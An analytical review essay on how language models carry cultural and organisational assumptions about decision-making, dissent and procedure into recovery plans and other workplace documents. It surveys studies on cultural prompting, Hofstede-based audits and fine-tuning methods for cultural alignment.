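A model that redesigns a process can affect people's say in decisions without writing anything about authority. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) describes a system that takes a flowchart of a process and a log of past cases. Software applies fixed rules to find possible improvements, such as removing a step that most cases skip. A model accepts or rejects each proposal and arranges the accepted ones into a plan, which the software then carries out on the flowchart. In simulations, the redesigns cut the average time to complete a case by up to 61.5%.

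Accepting or rejecting a proposal can require an assumption about how fixed the procedure is. In one example from Sai and colleagues, 99.8% of cases skip a step. The step might be redundant or a compulsory check that few cases need. The log doesn't record regulations, so the model has to infer which it is from the step's name, its place in the process and general knowledge. If the step were called "consult staff representative", the right answer could depend on the country's labour law or on a promise the firm had made to its staff. The researchers have the model flag such uncertainties for human review, but it seldom rejects a proposal outright because of them.

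The system weighs each change by its effect on time, cost, quality and flexibility. None of these covers who has a say in decisions, so removing a consultation looks like an improvement if it saves three days and nobody records what the consultation was for. The researchers didn't test whether models are especially likely to suggest removing consultations or approvals.

In *Conversational Process Model Redesign* (2025), the user chooses a change and describes it in ordinary language. The model matches the request to a known type of change and applies it to the flowchart. The experiments tested whether the model interpreted requests correctly and showed that clear descriptions from users were essential. Because the user chooses the change, the model has fewer chances to introduce its own assumptions about how the work should run, although a vague request still leaves room for them.

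#### Choosing the team

The best evidence about who receives authority comes from *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real developer profiles from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sorted them into 100 groups of ten, with two people each from Brazil, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They told GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat to act as a recruiter, choose six of the ten and give each a task from a list of 56. Each model did this ten times per group, which produced 3,000 teams.

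All three models were more likely to choose Nigerian candidates than otherwise similar Americans, with odds ratios of 1.46 for GPT, 1.54 for DeepSeek and 1.39 for Claude. An odds ratio of 1.46 raises a 60% chance of being chosen to about 69%. Parziale and colleagues contradict this in their introduction, where they write that Nigerians were less likely to be chosen and Britons were favoured, but in their results Britons did worse than Nigerians with every model. Pronouns had the largest effect. Compared with candidates who listed he/him, those who listed they/them had odds ratios of 0.03 with GPT and Claude and 0.17 with DeepSeek. An odds ratio of 0.03 lowers a 60% chance to about 4%.

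GPT also gave different work to people from different countries. The "organizational" category of tasks includes project management. The ratios below show how often GPT gave candidates from other countries an organisational task rather than a coding task, relative to Americans.

| Candidate's country | Organisational work relative to coding (United States = 1) |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.93 |
| United Kingdom | 2.09 |
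| India | 1.89 |
| Nigeria | 0.45 |

GPT was more likely to put candidates on the team if they gave their country as Nigeria rather than the United States, but less likely to give them organising work. Both GPT and DeepSeek were also less likely to give this work to candidates who listed she/her pronouns than to those who listed he/him, with ratios of 0.66 and 0.19 respectively.

This is unequal treatment of people, which is different from an assumption about how teams should work. Parziale and colleagues' prompt specified that an outside recruiter would choose the team and assign the tasks, so it could not test whether a model would recommend letting developers pick their own work. Testing that would require asking the model to propose a procedure for allocating tasks, without giving it any names.

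#### Emails and employment rules

A recovery plan usually comes with awkward messages, and a model's drafts of these show its assumptions about how people should raise difficult subjects. Nguyen and colleagues built a game in which the player is a human resources officer who resolves problems by email. In one scenario, a valued new engineer wants a private office, but the company gives these only to managers above a certain grade. The researchers compared over 600 emails and found that models wrote mostly formal, empathetic ones, while people's emails varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic too.

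Qwen 3 could make its own emails curt and informal on request only when given examples written by people. GPT-4o judged the emails and passed 54% of those from the best model and 23.5% of those from people. These pass rates don't show that employees would prefer the models' versions.

A considerate email isn't necessarily deferential, and a formal tone isn't the same as formal procedure. The scenarios also had an HR officer writing to staff, so they didn't test how a model writes to a superior. Rahman and Salam cite help with writing to a supervisor as a case where advice should be good by the user's own values. A fair test would have a model draft an objection to the boss's recovery plan without being told anything about the office, then check whether the objection is still clear despite any politeness.

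Plans can also contain legal assumptions, for example about overtime. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on English and Chinese versions of 60 short prompts about subjects such as tax and labour protection. The prompts named no country, and the researchers labelled the country assumed in each of 2,520 answers by hand. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of the English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. Without that instruction, the English answers were often general or covered several countries.

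This is one of the few tests that measure a default directly, and the language of the prompt clearly matters. A manager in Berlin who writes in English could get a recovery plan with US overtime rules. But Wang and Suresh's prompts were short phrases, not requests for plans, and labour law doesn't determine who may contradict a manager.

### Evaluation plans and research protocols

Development organisations often use a logical framework, a table that sets out what a project will do, what should change as a result and how that change will be measured. A logic model presents similar information as a diagram. Both involve a decision about who has the authority to define success. In a farming project, a donor might measure success by how many farmers attended training, while the farmers might care more about whether they still owe money after the harvest.

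Evaluators raised concerns early on. Simon reports in *ChatGPT in evaluation* that the consultant Silva Ferretti called ChatGPT a perfect bureaucrat, pedantic and by the book. Magodo-Matimba (2026) argues that most commercial AI relies on English-language data and Western frameworks, so oral traditions and community knowledge can drop out of evaluations unless evaluators protect them. The MERL Tech Initiative's landscape study *Made in Africa* (2025) describes fundamental misalignments between current AI tools and African contexts, including missing African languages.

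These are informed views from practitioners. Magodo-Matimba's concern about whose knowledge counts would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done so. American Evaluation Association (2025) advises users drafting logic models with AI to include the context and goals in the prompt, but doesn't compare the results with and without them. A researcher could ask an AI for logical frameworks for the same project, count how many indicators the donor and the community each choose, and check whether anyone outside the project office can change them.

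Research protocols have had more testing, nearly all of it about quality:

- For *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 participants, many of them librarians or data managers, rated plans for handling research data. They rated GPT's plans higher than both Llama's and the human-written ones, and only three of the 21 recognised GPT's plan as AI-written.
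- *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* scored proposals for accuracy and comprehensiveness. The human-written proposal got full marks from every human scorer and remained the gold standard.
- In work by Markey and colleagues that *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes, GPT-4's trial protocols scored above 80% on relevance and terminology but 40% or less on clinical logic and on references.

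These protocols also allocate authority. A data management plan determines who may approve access to the data, and a trial protocol can determine who may stop the trial. None of the three studies scored how this authority was allocated, so a plan could satisfy every reviewer while giving all such powers to the lead scientist.

AI review could make one style of document more common. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared one human-written and three AI-written proposals for each of eight projects. The AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point higher than human-written ones, but the human panel preferred the human-written proposal in five of the eight projects. If a company had one model write its plans and another check them, the second model might score a plan lower simply because its way of sharing decisions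 was unfamiliar. This is a guess, because the study tested scientific proposals rather than company plans.

Something similar could happen with research methods. *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025) argues that models recommend the statistical practices that are common in their training data, including mistaken ones. If many papers use a test without checking whether their data suit it, a model may recommend doing the same, and later papers will repeat the error. The paper describes this as a risk and doesn't measure it. Approval procedures copied from project management standards could spread in the same way.

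A study of lesson plans is a better example of how to study documents. Trust and colleagues asked ten local history teachers what they would type into a chatbot, then used similar prompts to collect 310 civics lesson plans from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The plans covered the Massachusetts eighth-grade curriculum and contained 2,230 activities. The researchers coded them with two established schemes, one for the kind of thinking an activity requires and one for how far a lesson includes the perspectives of different groups. The plans rarely required higher-order thinking or introduced diverse perspectives. Researchers could study recovery plans in the same way, by collecting prompts from working managers and coding each line of the resulting plans.

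### A recovery plan, line by line

The following plan is a constructed example in the style of a conventional project template, not model output. The labels show only what each line settles, and a dash means the line leaves the matter open.

| Line of the plan | Who decides | Who is accountable | How dissent is raised | How fixed the procedure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The project manager issues a new schedule on Wednesday. | Project manager | Project manager | – | Fixed date, free method |
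| 2. The steering committee approves any cut in scope. | Committee | – | – | Approval every time |
| 3. Each critical task has one named owner. | – | The owner | – | One rule, no paperwork |
| 4. Team members report risks to the project manager by Friday. | – | – | Upwards, to one person | Weekly deadline |
| 5. No change starts before the project manager signs the log. | Project manager | – | – | Strict, with no exceptions |
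| 6. The sponsor approves the message to the client. | Sponsor | – | – | Approval before sending |

The column for dissent is nearly empty. People can report risks under line 4, but nothing in the document provides for objections to the plan itself. Coders who search for telltale phrases would probably miss this omission because it leaves no words to find. Line 3 doesn't specify who chooses the owners, which matters a good deal to a developer about to be made one.

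The same six lines could read quite differently in a worker cooperative, which its members own and run, and in a firm with strict ranks. These versions are also invented, and real organisations of both kinds vary.

| | Worker cooperative | Firm with strict ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schedule | The team agrees a new schedule on Wednesday, and its elected coordinator writes it up. | The project manager drafts a schedule, and the department head issues it on Wednesday. |
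| 2. Scope | The team votes on what to cut. Cuts that affect other teams go to the members' meeting. | The department head decides what to cut. |
| 3. Tasks | One member looks after each critical task, but the whole team answers for the result. | Each section head answers for the section's critical tasks. |
| 4. Risks | Anyone may raise a risk or oppose the plan at the daily meeting, and the minutes record it. | Staff tell their section head in private. The section head reports any threat to the deadline the same day. |
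| 5. Changes | A change goes on the shared board for a day. If nobody objects in writing, work starts. | The section head gives a spoken order, and an assistant updates the log later. |
| 6. Client | The team agrees the message, and the member who knows the client best phones. | The department head phones the client's department head. Nobody else discusses the delay with the client. |

The delay, deadline and critical tasks are the same in all three versions. The cooperative has more written procedures for risks and changes than the ranked firm, because its members need a record of what they agreed, while the firm's section head can give an order.

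Jayasundara's coding rules would classify these plans poorly. They would label the cooperative's plan collectivist because of its votes and shared responsibility, which seems fair. But they would count the department head's directives towards individualism and the spoken orders as minimal procedural control. The plan with the strictest chain of command could therefore score high on individualism and low on uncertainty avoidance, the same profile Jayasundara found in ChatGPT's plans for American teams.

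## What changing the prompt achieves

A manager who gets a recovery plan written for a different kind of office can't retrain the model but can change the prompt. Researchers have tried naming a country, switching language, describing the organisation, adding facts about the company and rewording the question. Nearly all of these can change the answers, but it is harder to tell whether the new answers suit the people who have to use them.

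### Naming a country

Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or culture to answer for. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They put ten survey questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed the answers on the map of national values that Nguyen and Ahmad later used. When the prompt named no country, the answers of all five models fell near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. Naming a country moved the answers of GPT-4 and its two successors closer to those of real respondents for 71–81% of countries and territories.

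*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the questions to test open-weight models. The questions cover subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride, not work. The improvement is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the models started near one side of the map. Any move towards the middle would bring them closer to most of the world, even without any information about the country in the prompt.

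Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, devised a measure that allows for this. They had ten models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. For each country, they took the distance between its real scores and the average of all the countries, and divided it by the distance between its real scores and the models' answers. A model that always gave the average would get a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, slightly more than 1 for Germany, Japan, India and Spain, and less than 1 for the other 15 countries, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. For those 15, the average would have been a better guess than the models' answers. This is a poor result for a method meant to fit answers to a country, though the arbitrary constants in the questionnaire's formulas may account for some of it.

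Luther and Brown published two studies in December 2025 that used the same questionnaire. *The American Ghost in the Machine* tested eight models, first with no country in the prompt and then with each of six countries. With no country in the prompt, five of the eight models scored closest to the United States. The table gives the average gap between the models' scores and Hofstede's, in points per dimension.

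| Country | Gap before naming it | Gap after naming it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| India | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| Iran | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| Japan | 34.9 | 28.2 |
| China | 34.9 | 28.9 |
| France | 27.3 | 31.0 |

Seven of the eight models moved closer overall, but the average gap fell only from 28 points to 25. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large improved most, by about 24% each. The paper gives 31% and 33% because it divides by the gap after the change instead of the original gap. Llama 3.1 got 38% worse. France was the strangest case, since every model that answered as a French person ended up closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

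#### Power distance in Japan and France

This study's appendix also shows how naming a country in the prompt affects models' power distance scores. The table below compares each model's scores when it answers as two different nationalities, so the formula's constant cancels out. Hofstede's power distance scores are 40 for the United States, 54 for Japan and 68 for France.

| | Japan minus United States | France minus United States |
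|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's scores | +14 | +28 |
| GPT-5 | +74 | +47 |
| Llama 3.1 | +60 | +13 |
| GPT-4.1 | +55 | −16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +22 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +22 | −20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +19 | −49 |
| Mistral Large | −2 | −2 |
| GPT-4 | −3 | −26 |

GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 made the difference in power distance between Japan and the United States roughly four to five times as large as it is in Hofstede's data, as one would expect if they drew on the cliché of the silent Japanese subordinate. But six of the eight models scored France below the United States, although Hofstede's scores put it well above. Luther and Brown write that the models' answers on power distance reflected real surveys well, with lower scores for democracies, but Japan and France are both democracies and the models got both wrong.

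The second study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), covers six models and only two countries, the United States and China. Naming China in an English prompt cut the average gap between the models' scores and China's from 37 points per dimension to 26. That is still larger than the 18-point gap to the American scores when the prompt named no country. Naming the United States widened the gap to the American scores by about a point, perhaps because the models' answers already leaned American and the prompt pushed them too far in that direction.

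The effect on power distance again depended on the model. Naming China raised the scores of GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by 46 to 89 points and lowered the scores of GPT-4 and the two DeepSeek models by 4 to 9 points.

Small differences in these tables may be noise. Luther and Brown used the same questions and the same no-country prompt in both studies, yet GPT-4.1's power distance score differs by 22 points between the two studies, after subtracting the constants. GPT-5's 74-point gap is much too large to dismiss as noise, but the gaps of about 20 points for Claude and DeepSeek could be noise.

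### Changing the language

A bilingual manager could write the prompt in another language instead of naming a country. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, asked OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in English and Chinese. In Chinese, both models gave more weight to the group and more often explained people's behaviour by circumstances than by character. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) illustrates the second difference with a colleague's mistake, which one person might attribute to the individual and another to workload or unclear instructions. A plan to recover from the mistake would look quite different depending on which explanation the model gave.

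Lu and colleagues also asked GPT which of two slogans an insurance company should use, one about "your future" or one about "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. On health advice, *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models were more likely to recommend a therapist for a friend when the prompt was in English than when it was in Chinese. The prompt's language can therefore affect recommendations as well as survey ratings.

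Sun and Wang (2025) dispute the result for English and Chinese in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*. They tested eight newer models using 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 per task in the original study, and found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments. They conclude that the original effects came from particular models and tasks.

Sun and Wang's data don't quite support the claim that language hardly matters. They tested eight models in four experiments, which gives 32 comparisons. One or two of these should be statistically significant by chance, but they report seven, spread over five models. In one experiment, they also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could easily hide an effect of language. They also had to write their own test items because Lu and colleagues hadn't released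 theirs. Most likely, language affects some models on some questions, which isn't much use to someone who wants a predictable change.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* also reports uneven results. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese without naming a country cut the total distance to China's scores by 15%, about half the effect of naming China in English. Naming China in a Chinese prompt left the models further from China's scores than naming it in English did. On power distance, the switch to Chinese moved GPT-4.1's score from 11 to 93 and GPT-4's from 58 to 0. GPT-4.1 stayed above 90 in Chinese even when it answered as an American, so the jump may come from how it interpreted one or two translated questions.

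#### The same country in two languages

The April 2026 audit of personal dilemmas separates the effect of language from that of country better than these studies do. Jeripity Venkata added a sentence such as "I am from India" to each dilemma and gave it to the models in both English and the user's language. Both versions are compared against the same disputed survey benchmark, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The table shows how much more individualist the advice was in the user's language than in English, on the judges' scale of 1 to 5.

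| Model | User's language minus English | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.14 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.14 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.09 | 0.097 |

Claude became slightly more collectivist in the user's language, Gemini slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4 didn't change significantly. These effects are small. With three tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0167. Claude's result just misses that threshold, and Gemini's misses it clearly. The AI judges may also score the same advice differently in different languages, as the correction for Chinese answers in *LLM-GLOBE* suggests. But this wouldn't easily explain why Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions, since the same judges scored both.

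Naming the country had a larger effect. Nigeria is the clearest case because all the prompts for Nigerian users were in English. The advice averaged 4.17 when the prompt didn't name the country, and 3.77 and 3.78 in two runs that included "I am from Nigeria". Adding that sentence therefore made the advice about 0.4 points more collectivist. The judges knew the user was Nigerian in every case, so their expectations about Nigeria shouldn't have caused the difference.

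When the prompt named no country, only Hindi stood out: advice in Hindi averaged 3.15, while advice in Chinese, Russian, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish, German and Japanese averaged between 3.90 and 4.10. Jeripity Venkata translated the prompts with Google Translate and notes that formal Hindi can be more deferential than casual English, so the models may have been responding to tone. Only one of the ten dilemmas behind these averages is about a manager.

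### Describing the organisation

Organisations in the same country differ a great deal, so describing the organisation in the prompt seems more promising than naming the country. Ontrup and colleagues wrote an organisational-culture prompt for each type in the Competing Values Framework and gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek V3. Each prompt told the model that it was an employee of an organisation with a particular culture, described that culture and listed the values that the answers should reflect. The hierarchy prompt, for instance, described the culture as "formalized, structured, and rule-driven". The models then filled in two questionnaires, one on business ethics and one on working with suppliers and customers to protect the environment.

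The roles strongly affected the models' answers. All five models agreed that social responsibility and profit can go together when they had no role, but when they were given roles, agreement was highest in the clan role and lowest in the market role. The effect also depended on the model. Llama rated environmental cooperation highly in the clan and hierarchy roles and much lower in the other two, so the same role description could lead different models to give different advice.

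This shows that models respond to a description of an organisation, but not that they understand it. The prompts told the models which values to express, so some of the change comes from following instructions. But that does not easily explain why agreement that being ethical is the most important thing a firm can do was highest in the market role, when only the hierarchy prompt mentioned ethics.

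The roles also made the answers less coherent. The table gives Cronbach's alpha for four of the five scales.

| | Responsibility and profit | Long-term gains | Suppliers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Clan | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Adhocracy | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Market | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Hierarchy | 0.03 | −0.56 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

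Only four of the 16 alpha values for the separate roles reach the usual minimum of 0.70. Alpha also falls when the answers hardly vary, which may explain some of the low values for the clan role, where many ratings were near the top of the scale. This lack of variation can't explain the −0.56 for the hierarchy role. Ontrup and colleagues dropped the ethics scales and analysed single questions instead.

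None of the questions was about who approves a plan or how staff object to one. A model in the hierarchy role might well write a recovery plan with more sign-offs, but this experiment can't confirm it.

### Adding context or rewording the request

The "trendslop" researchers tested better wording and more background, two remedies that many users would try first. They tested each in more than 15,000 trials, using only ChatGPT and the same seven strategic choices as before.

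For the first set, Romasanta and colleagues reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised it a reward for success. ChatGPT's preferences for distinctive products over cheap ones, and for technology that assists workers over technology that replaces them, changed by less than 2% whatever the researchers tried. On the other five choices, including centralisation, the answers moved by 22% on average, sometimes towards the usual preference and sometimes away from it. Most of this movement came from reversing the options, which doesn't make the advice any better suited to the company.

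In the second set, the researchers described different companies, such as a technology start-up, a bank, a traditional construction firm and a Chinese company. The descriptions ranged from a single phrase to a detailed account, and they shifted the answers by 11% on average, again in either direction. If ChatGPT recommended decentralisation 90 times in 100 without any context, it would still do so about 80 times after a drop of that size.

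Romasanta and colleagues conclude that context doesn't remove the bias. That is probably right for the two preferences that never changed, but less certain for centralisation. The article gives no correct answer for each company, and perhaps both the bank and the start-up should have given their branches more freedom. A stricter test would describe a company that clearly needs central control, such as one whose branches have bought incompatible software, and count how often the model still recommended autonomy.

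Ontrup and colleagues may have found stronger effects because their prompts instructed the model to reflect certain values, whereas the "trendslop" contexts described a company and left the model to work out what followed for the decision. The tasks also differed, but if the prompts explain the results, a manager should state a rule the plan has to follow, such as "the team decides what to drop", rather than rely on the model to infer it from "we are a small software firm".

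#### Arguing the other side

Romasanta and colleagues also recommend asking the model for the strongest possible case for the option it tends to reject. A manager who gets the team-meeting plan would ask for the best argument for taking the delay to a steering committee. This could well turn up a consideration that the first answer left out, such as a contract clause requiring a signature from the client's director. But they report no trial of the technique, and a model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so the manager would still have to choose between two good arguments. They also suggest putting each option in a separate prompt, which at least stops the order of the options from influencing the answer.

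In anthropological prompting, the model reasons about a person's social background, values and circumstances before answering. AlKhamissi and colleagues proposed it for simulating survey respondents in a 2024 study of Egyptian and American culture, which Sukiennik and colleagues discuss. The method might reduce stereotyping, since it directs attention to differences within a country. For a recovery plan, though, the model would have to invent most of those circumstances unless the manager supplied them.

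### Playing a respondent and advising one

Many of these results look contradictory partly because the prompts set different tasks. Luther and Brown's prompt for Japan begins "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." The model has to predict someone else's answer. In Jeripity Venkata's prompt, a user from Japan wants to know what to do, so the model has to make a recommendation.

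An accurate prediction of how employees behave can be a bad recommendation for how they should work. A model prompted to answer as a Japanese employee might respond that subordinates are "usually" afraid to contradict their boss, which may be an accurate description of an office. If the same model advised that office on a late project, it could use this knowledge to propose that people submit concerns anonymously before the meeting. The model would have a high power distance score, even though its plan would make it easier to disagree. Another model might use the same knowledge to leave objections out of the plan altogether, and both models would get the same score on the questionnaire.

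MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* suggests that an American firm hoping to sell in China should ask a model to take the role of an average person living there. That makes sense when the firm needs to predict how customers might react to a slogan, provided someone checks the predictions with real customers. But a project manager in Osaka who wants advice on a work process isn't asking what the average Japanese person would say, and the team may be nothing like the average.

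The studies also measure success differently. Tao and colleagues counted a country as a success if cultural prompting moved the answers any closer to it, whereas Sukiennik and colleagues compared the answers with a simple average. Cultural prompting can therefore succeed by the first measure but fail by the second, even with the same answers.

### A prompt that states how the work is run

A manager can avoid much of this guesswork by leaving out the country and stating the four things that a recovery plan would otherwise have to assume. This example is for a team that makes its own decisions:

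> Our project is two weeks late and the deadline is fixed. Write a one-page recovery plan for a team of seven. At its Monday meeting, the team decides what to drop. Nobody outside the team needs to approve this unless it changes the contract. Each task has one named owner, and the team as a whole answers to the client for the result. Anyone may object to any part of the plan, in the meeting or in writing, and gets an answer before work on that part starts. Keep one shared task list, and don't add sign-offs, a change log or weekly reports. If the plan needs a decision that these rules don't cover, ask me who makes it.

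A firm with a strict hierarchy would keep the prompt's headings and change the rules under them. The department head might decide what to drop, and staff might take objections to their section head in private. The prompt replaces the model's assumption with a fact about the organisation, though it doesn't make either arrangement better. It also lists separately four things that "we have a hierarchical culture" would combine, so a team can ask for single owners without also getting a steering committee.

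The prompt as a whole is untested. Some of its parts resemble things that researchers have tried:

| Part of the prompt | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Company context shifted ChatGPT's strategic choices, including centralisation, by 11% on average (Romasanta and colleagues) | A test in which the prompt states who decides |
| Accountability | None | Any test at all |
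| Disagreement | Models gave roughly balanced advice when a user described an office where objecting was risky (Jeripity Venkata) | The same question without that description |
| Formality | A "rule-driven" role changed sustainability ratings (Ontrup and colleagues) | Scores for sign-offs, logs and reports in real plans |
| Asking about gaps | None | A count of how often the model asks and how often it assumes |

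The prompt will probably work better than a country name because it gives direct instructions and doesn't invite a stereotype. But models don't follow every instruction, and a plan can follow the wording of "no sign-offs" while still sending each change to the project manager "for confirmation". Checking each line of the plan against the four rules takes a few minutes and would catch this.

Sometimes the country still matters, because overtime rules and public holidays depend on it. The manager can then name it for that purpose only, for example by asking the model to apply German working-time law. It is unclear whether this would also lead the model to base the rest of the plan on assumptions about German offices, but the manager can easily test this by running the prompt with and without that request.

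In a fuller experiment, researchers would write two versions of each of the four rules, one for the self-managing team and one for the ranked firm, and test all 16 combinations. They would score each plan separately for decisions, accountability, disagreement and formality. If the model handles these four separately, changing the formality rule should add or remove sign-offs without changing who decides. If adding a change log also brought back the steering committee, that would be direct evidence that the model treats hierarchy as a single package.

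## What training and an organisation's own documents achieve

A prompt helps only the people who remember to use it. Training can change what a model recommends by default, and a company can connect a model to its handbooks and past plans so that nobody has to explain how the firm works each time. Researchers have mostly tested the training methods on differences between countries, often using survey answers both to train the model and to test it.

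### Training on survey answers

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) built *CultureLLM*, an early and popular system of this kind. For each of nine cultures, they paired 50 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, with that culture's average answers. They used GPT-4 to reword the questions and produce more examples, but the rewording was sometimes poor, and one version changed making parents proud to bringing them "vanity". The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the examples to make a separate model for each culture, which cost about $6 each.

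These models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average across 59 sets of texts. But nearly all the tests involved labelling texts as things such as hate speech, offensive language or spam, and one of the "Korean" sets consists of English Reddit posts. The training questions cover whether work is a duty to society and whether it should come before spare time, but not who should make decisions at work. Li and colleagues also collected answers to 65 open questions, and an AI judge picked the trained model's answers more often in eight of the nine cultures. These questions were on the same seven topics as the training questions, so they don't show whether the training would also affect a recovery plan.

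*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) replaced the rewording with simulated conversations. GPT-3.5 played both sides of a discussion about a survey question between Lily, an English-speaking character, and a partner from another culture, such as Abdul. The prompt included the survey answer from Abdul's culture and told him to stick to it. GPT-4 then extracted the partner's opinions and checked them against the survey. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 41,000 examples, which they used to train eight versions of GPT-3.5.

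The method invites stereotyping because the finished example attributes both the survey answer and the reasons GPT-3.5 made up for it to a whole people. In one extracted opinion, "the Arabian" equates parents' happiness with personal success.

On VSM 2013, the trained models came closer to Hofstede's country scores than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The size of the gain is unclear because Li and colleagues show it only in a chart and chose the formula's constants to fit Hofstede's data. They also had 24 people learn about a culture by chatting with either a trained model or GPT-4, and then take VSM 2013 as an exam. People who used the trained models came closer to the official scores, with an average distance of 176, compared with 216 for the GPT-4 group. But a distance of 176 across six dimensions is about 72 points per dimension, on scales that run from roughly 0 to 100. The suggested chat topics also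 included disagreeing with one's boss and having two bosses, both of which are on the exam.

Neither system seems to have lost much general ability. CultureLLM's scores on reasoning and maths tests mostly held up, and so did CulturePark's on reasoning.

### Better at answering, or better at culture?

A trained model can score higher simply because it follows the test's instructions better. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found signs of this when they repeated CultureLLM's method on newer open models. They trained a separate adapter, a small add-on to the model, for each of ten cultures and tested every adapter on offensive-language texts from all ten. If the training had taught Llama 3.1 about Korean culture, the Korean adapter should have done best on the Korean texts, but they found no such pattern.

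After survey training, the share of invalid answers from the chat version of Llama fell from 21% to 11%, but its accuracy score also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100. The base version's accuracy score rose from 23.8 to 27.2. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey training makes a model better at following instructions but does not necessarily improve its grasp of cultural values.

The paper's measure of how distinct the adapters were rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for the chat version of Llama when examples of social norms in everyday situations were added. It divides each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter got on that culture. Ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, so a high value doesn't prove that the adapters differ.

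Training for one group can also leave another worse served. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a test on Bielik, a Polish model, using a survey question about the importance of God. The researchers trained the model on the five worst-served groups' answers to other questions. This took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor and cut the measured bias by 16.8%. The model then served all five groups better, but the worst-served groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of Americans. A company that tuned a model for its Ohio office would also need to check the model's advice for Shanghai.

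### Training on the model's own answers

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to do without outside data on each culture. Their method, CultureSPA, has four steps:

1. Llama 3 writes about 13,000 new questions modelled on 260 from the World Values Survey.
2. It answers each one with no country in the prompt, and again as a person from each of 18 countries.
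3. The researchers keep only the cases where naming the country changed the answer.
4. They fine-tune Llama 3 on those 62,127 answers.

The third step is based on the idea that an answer that never changes probably reflects the model's default, while one that changes contains some knowledge of the country. A changed answer could equally contain a stereotype. Still, training on the changed answers worked better than training on the unchanged ones, and training on the unchanged ones lowered the scores for Asian and African countries.

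The overall gain was small. On a scale where 100 means matching the most common answer to every survey question, naming the country gave an average score of 66.2, and the training raised it to 67.3. Scores for Kenya and Nigeria rose by more than two points each, while those for China and Ethiopia fell. Asking the untrained model to consider how the country relates to other cultures scored 67.5, so a better prompt achieved as much as the training. Combining the training with better prompts raised the score to 69.1.

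The training lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 79.3% to 77.9% and left general knowledge unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested cultural fit only on survey questions and list this as a main limitation.

### Searching for a prompt made of numbers

Soft prompt tuning leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and adjusts a short input instead. A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists placed before the user's question, and the lists needn't correspond to real words. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, each soft prompt has ten lists, and the aim is to find numbers that make the model answer the VSM 2013 survey as people from a given country do.

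Training usually relies on gradients, which show how a tiny change to each number would affect the error. That doesn't work here, because the error is known only after the model has written answers to the whole questionnaire and the formula has turned them into six scores. The researchers use a trial-and-error search called differential evolution instead:

1. Start with seven candidate prompts, made from words such as "culture" and "collectivistic".
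2. Have the model answer the questionnaire with each candidate in front of the questions.
3. Calculate the error, which is the average gap between the model's six scores and the country's.
4. Make a variant of each candidate, and keep the variant only if its error is lower.
5. Repeat for up to 50 rounds.

The variants come from this formula, applied to every number in the prompt:

new = x + 0.9 × (best − x + b − c)

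Here x is the current value, "best" is the value in the candidate with the lowest error, and b and c come from two other candidates chosen at random. If x is 0.010, best is 0.020, b is 0.012 and c is 0.007, the new value is 0.0235. The variant takes about nine-tenths of its numbers from this formula and keeps the rest from the old candidate.

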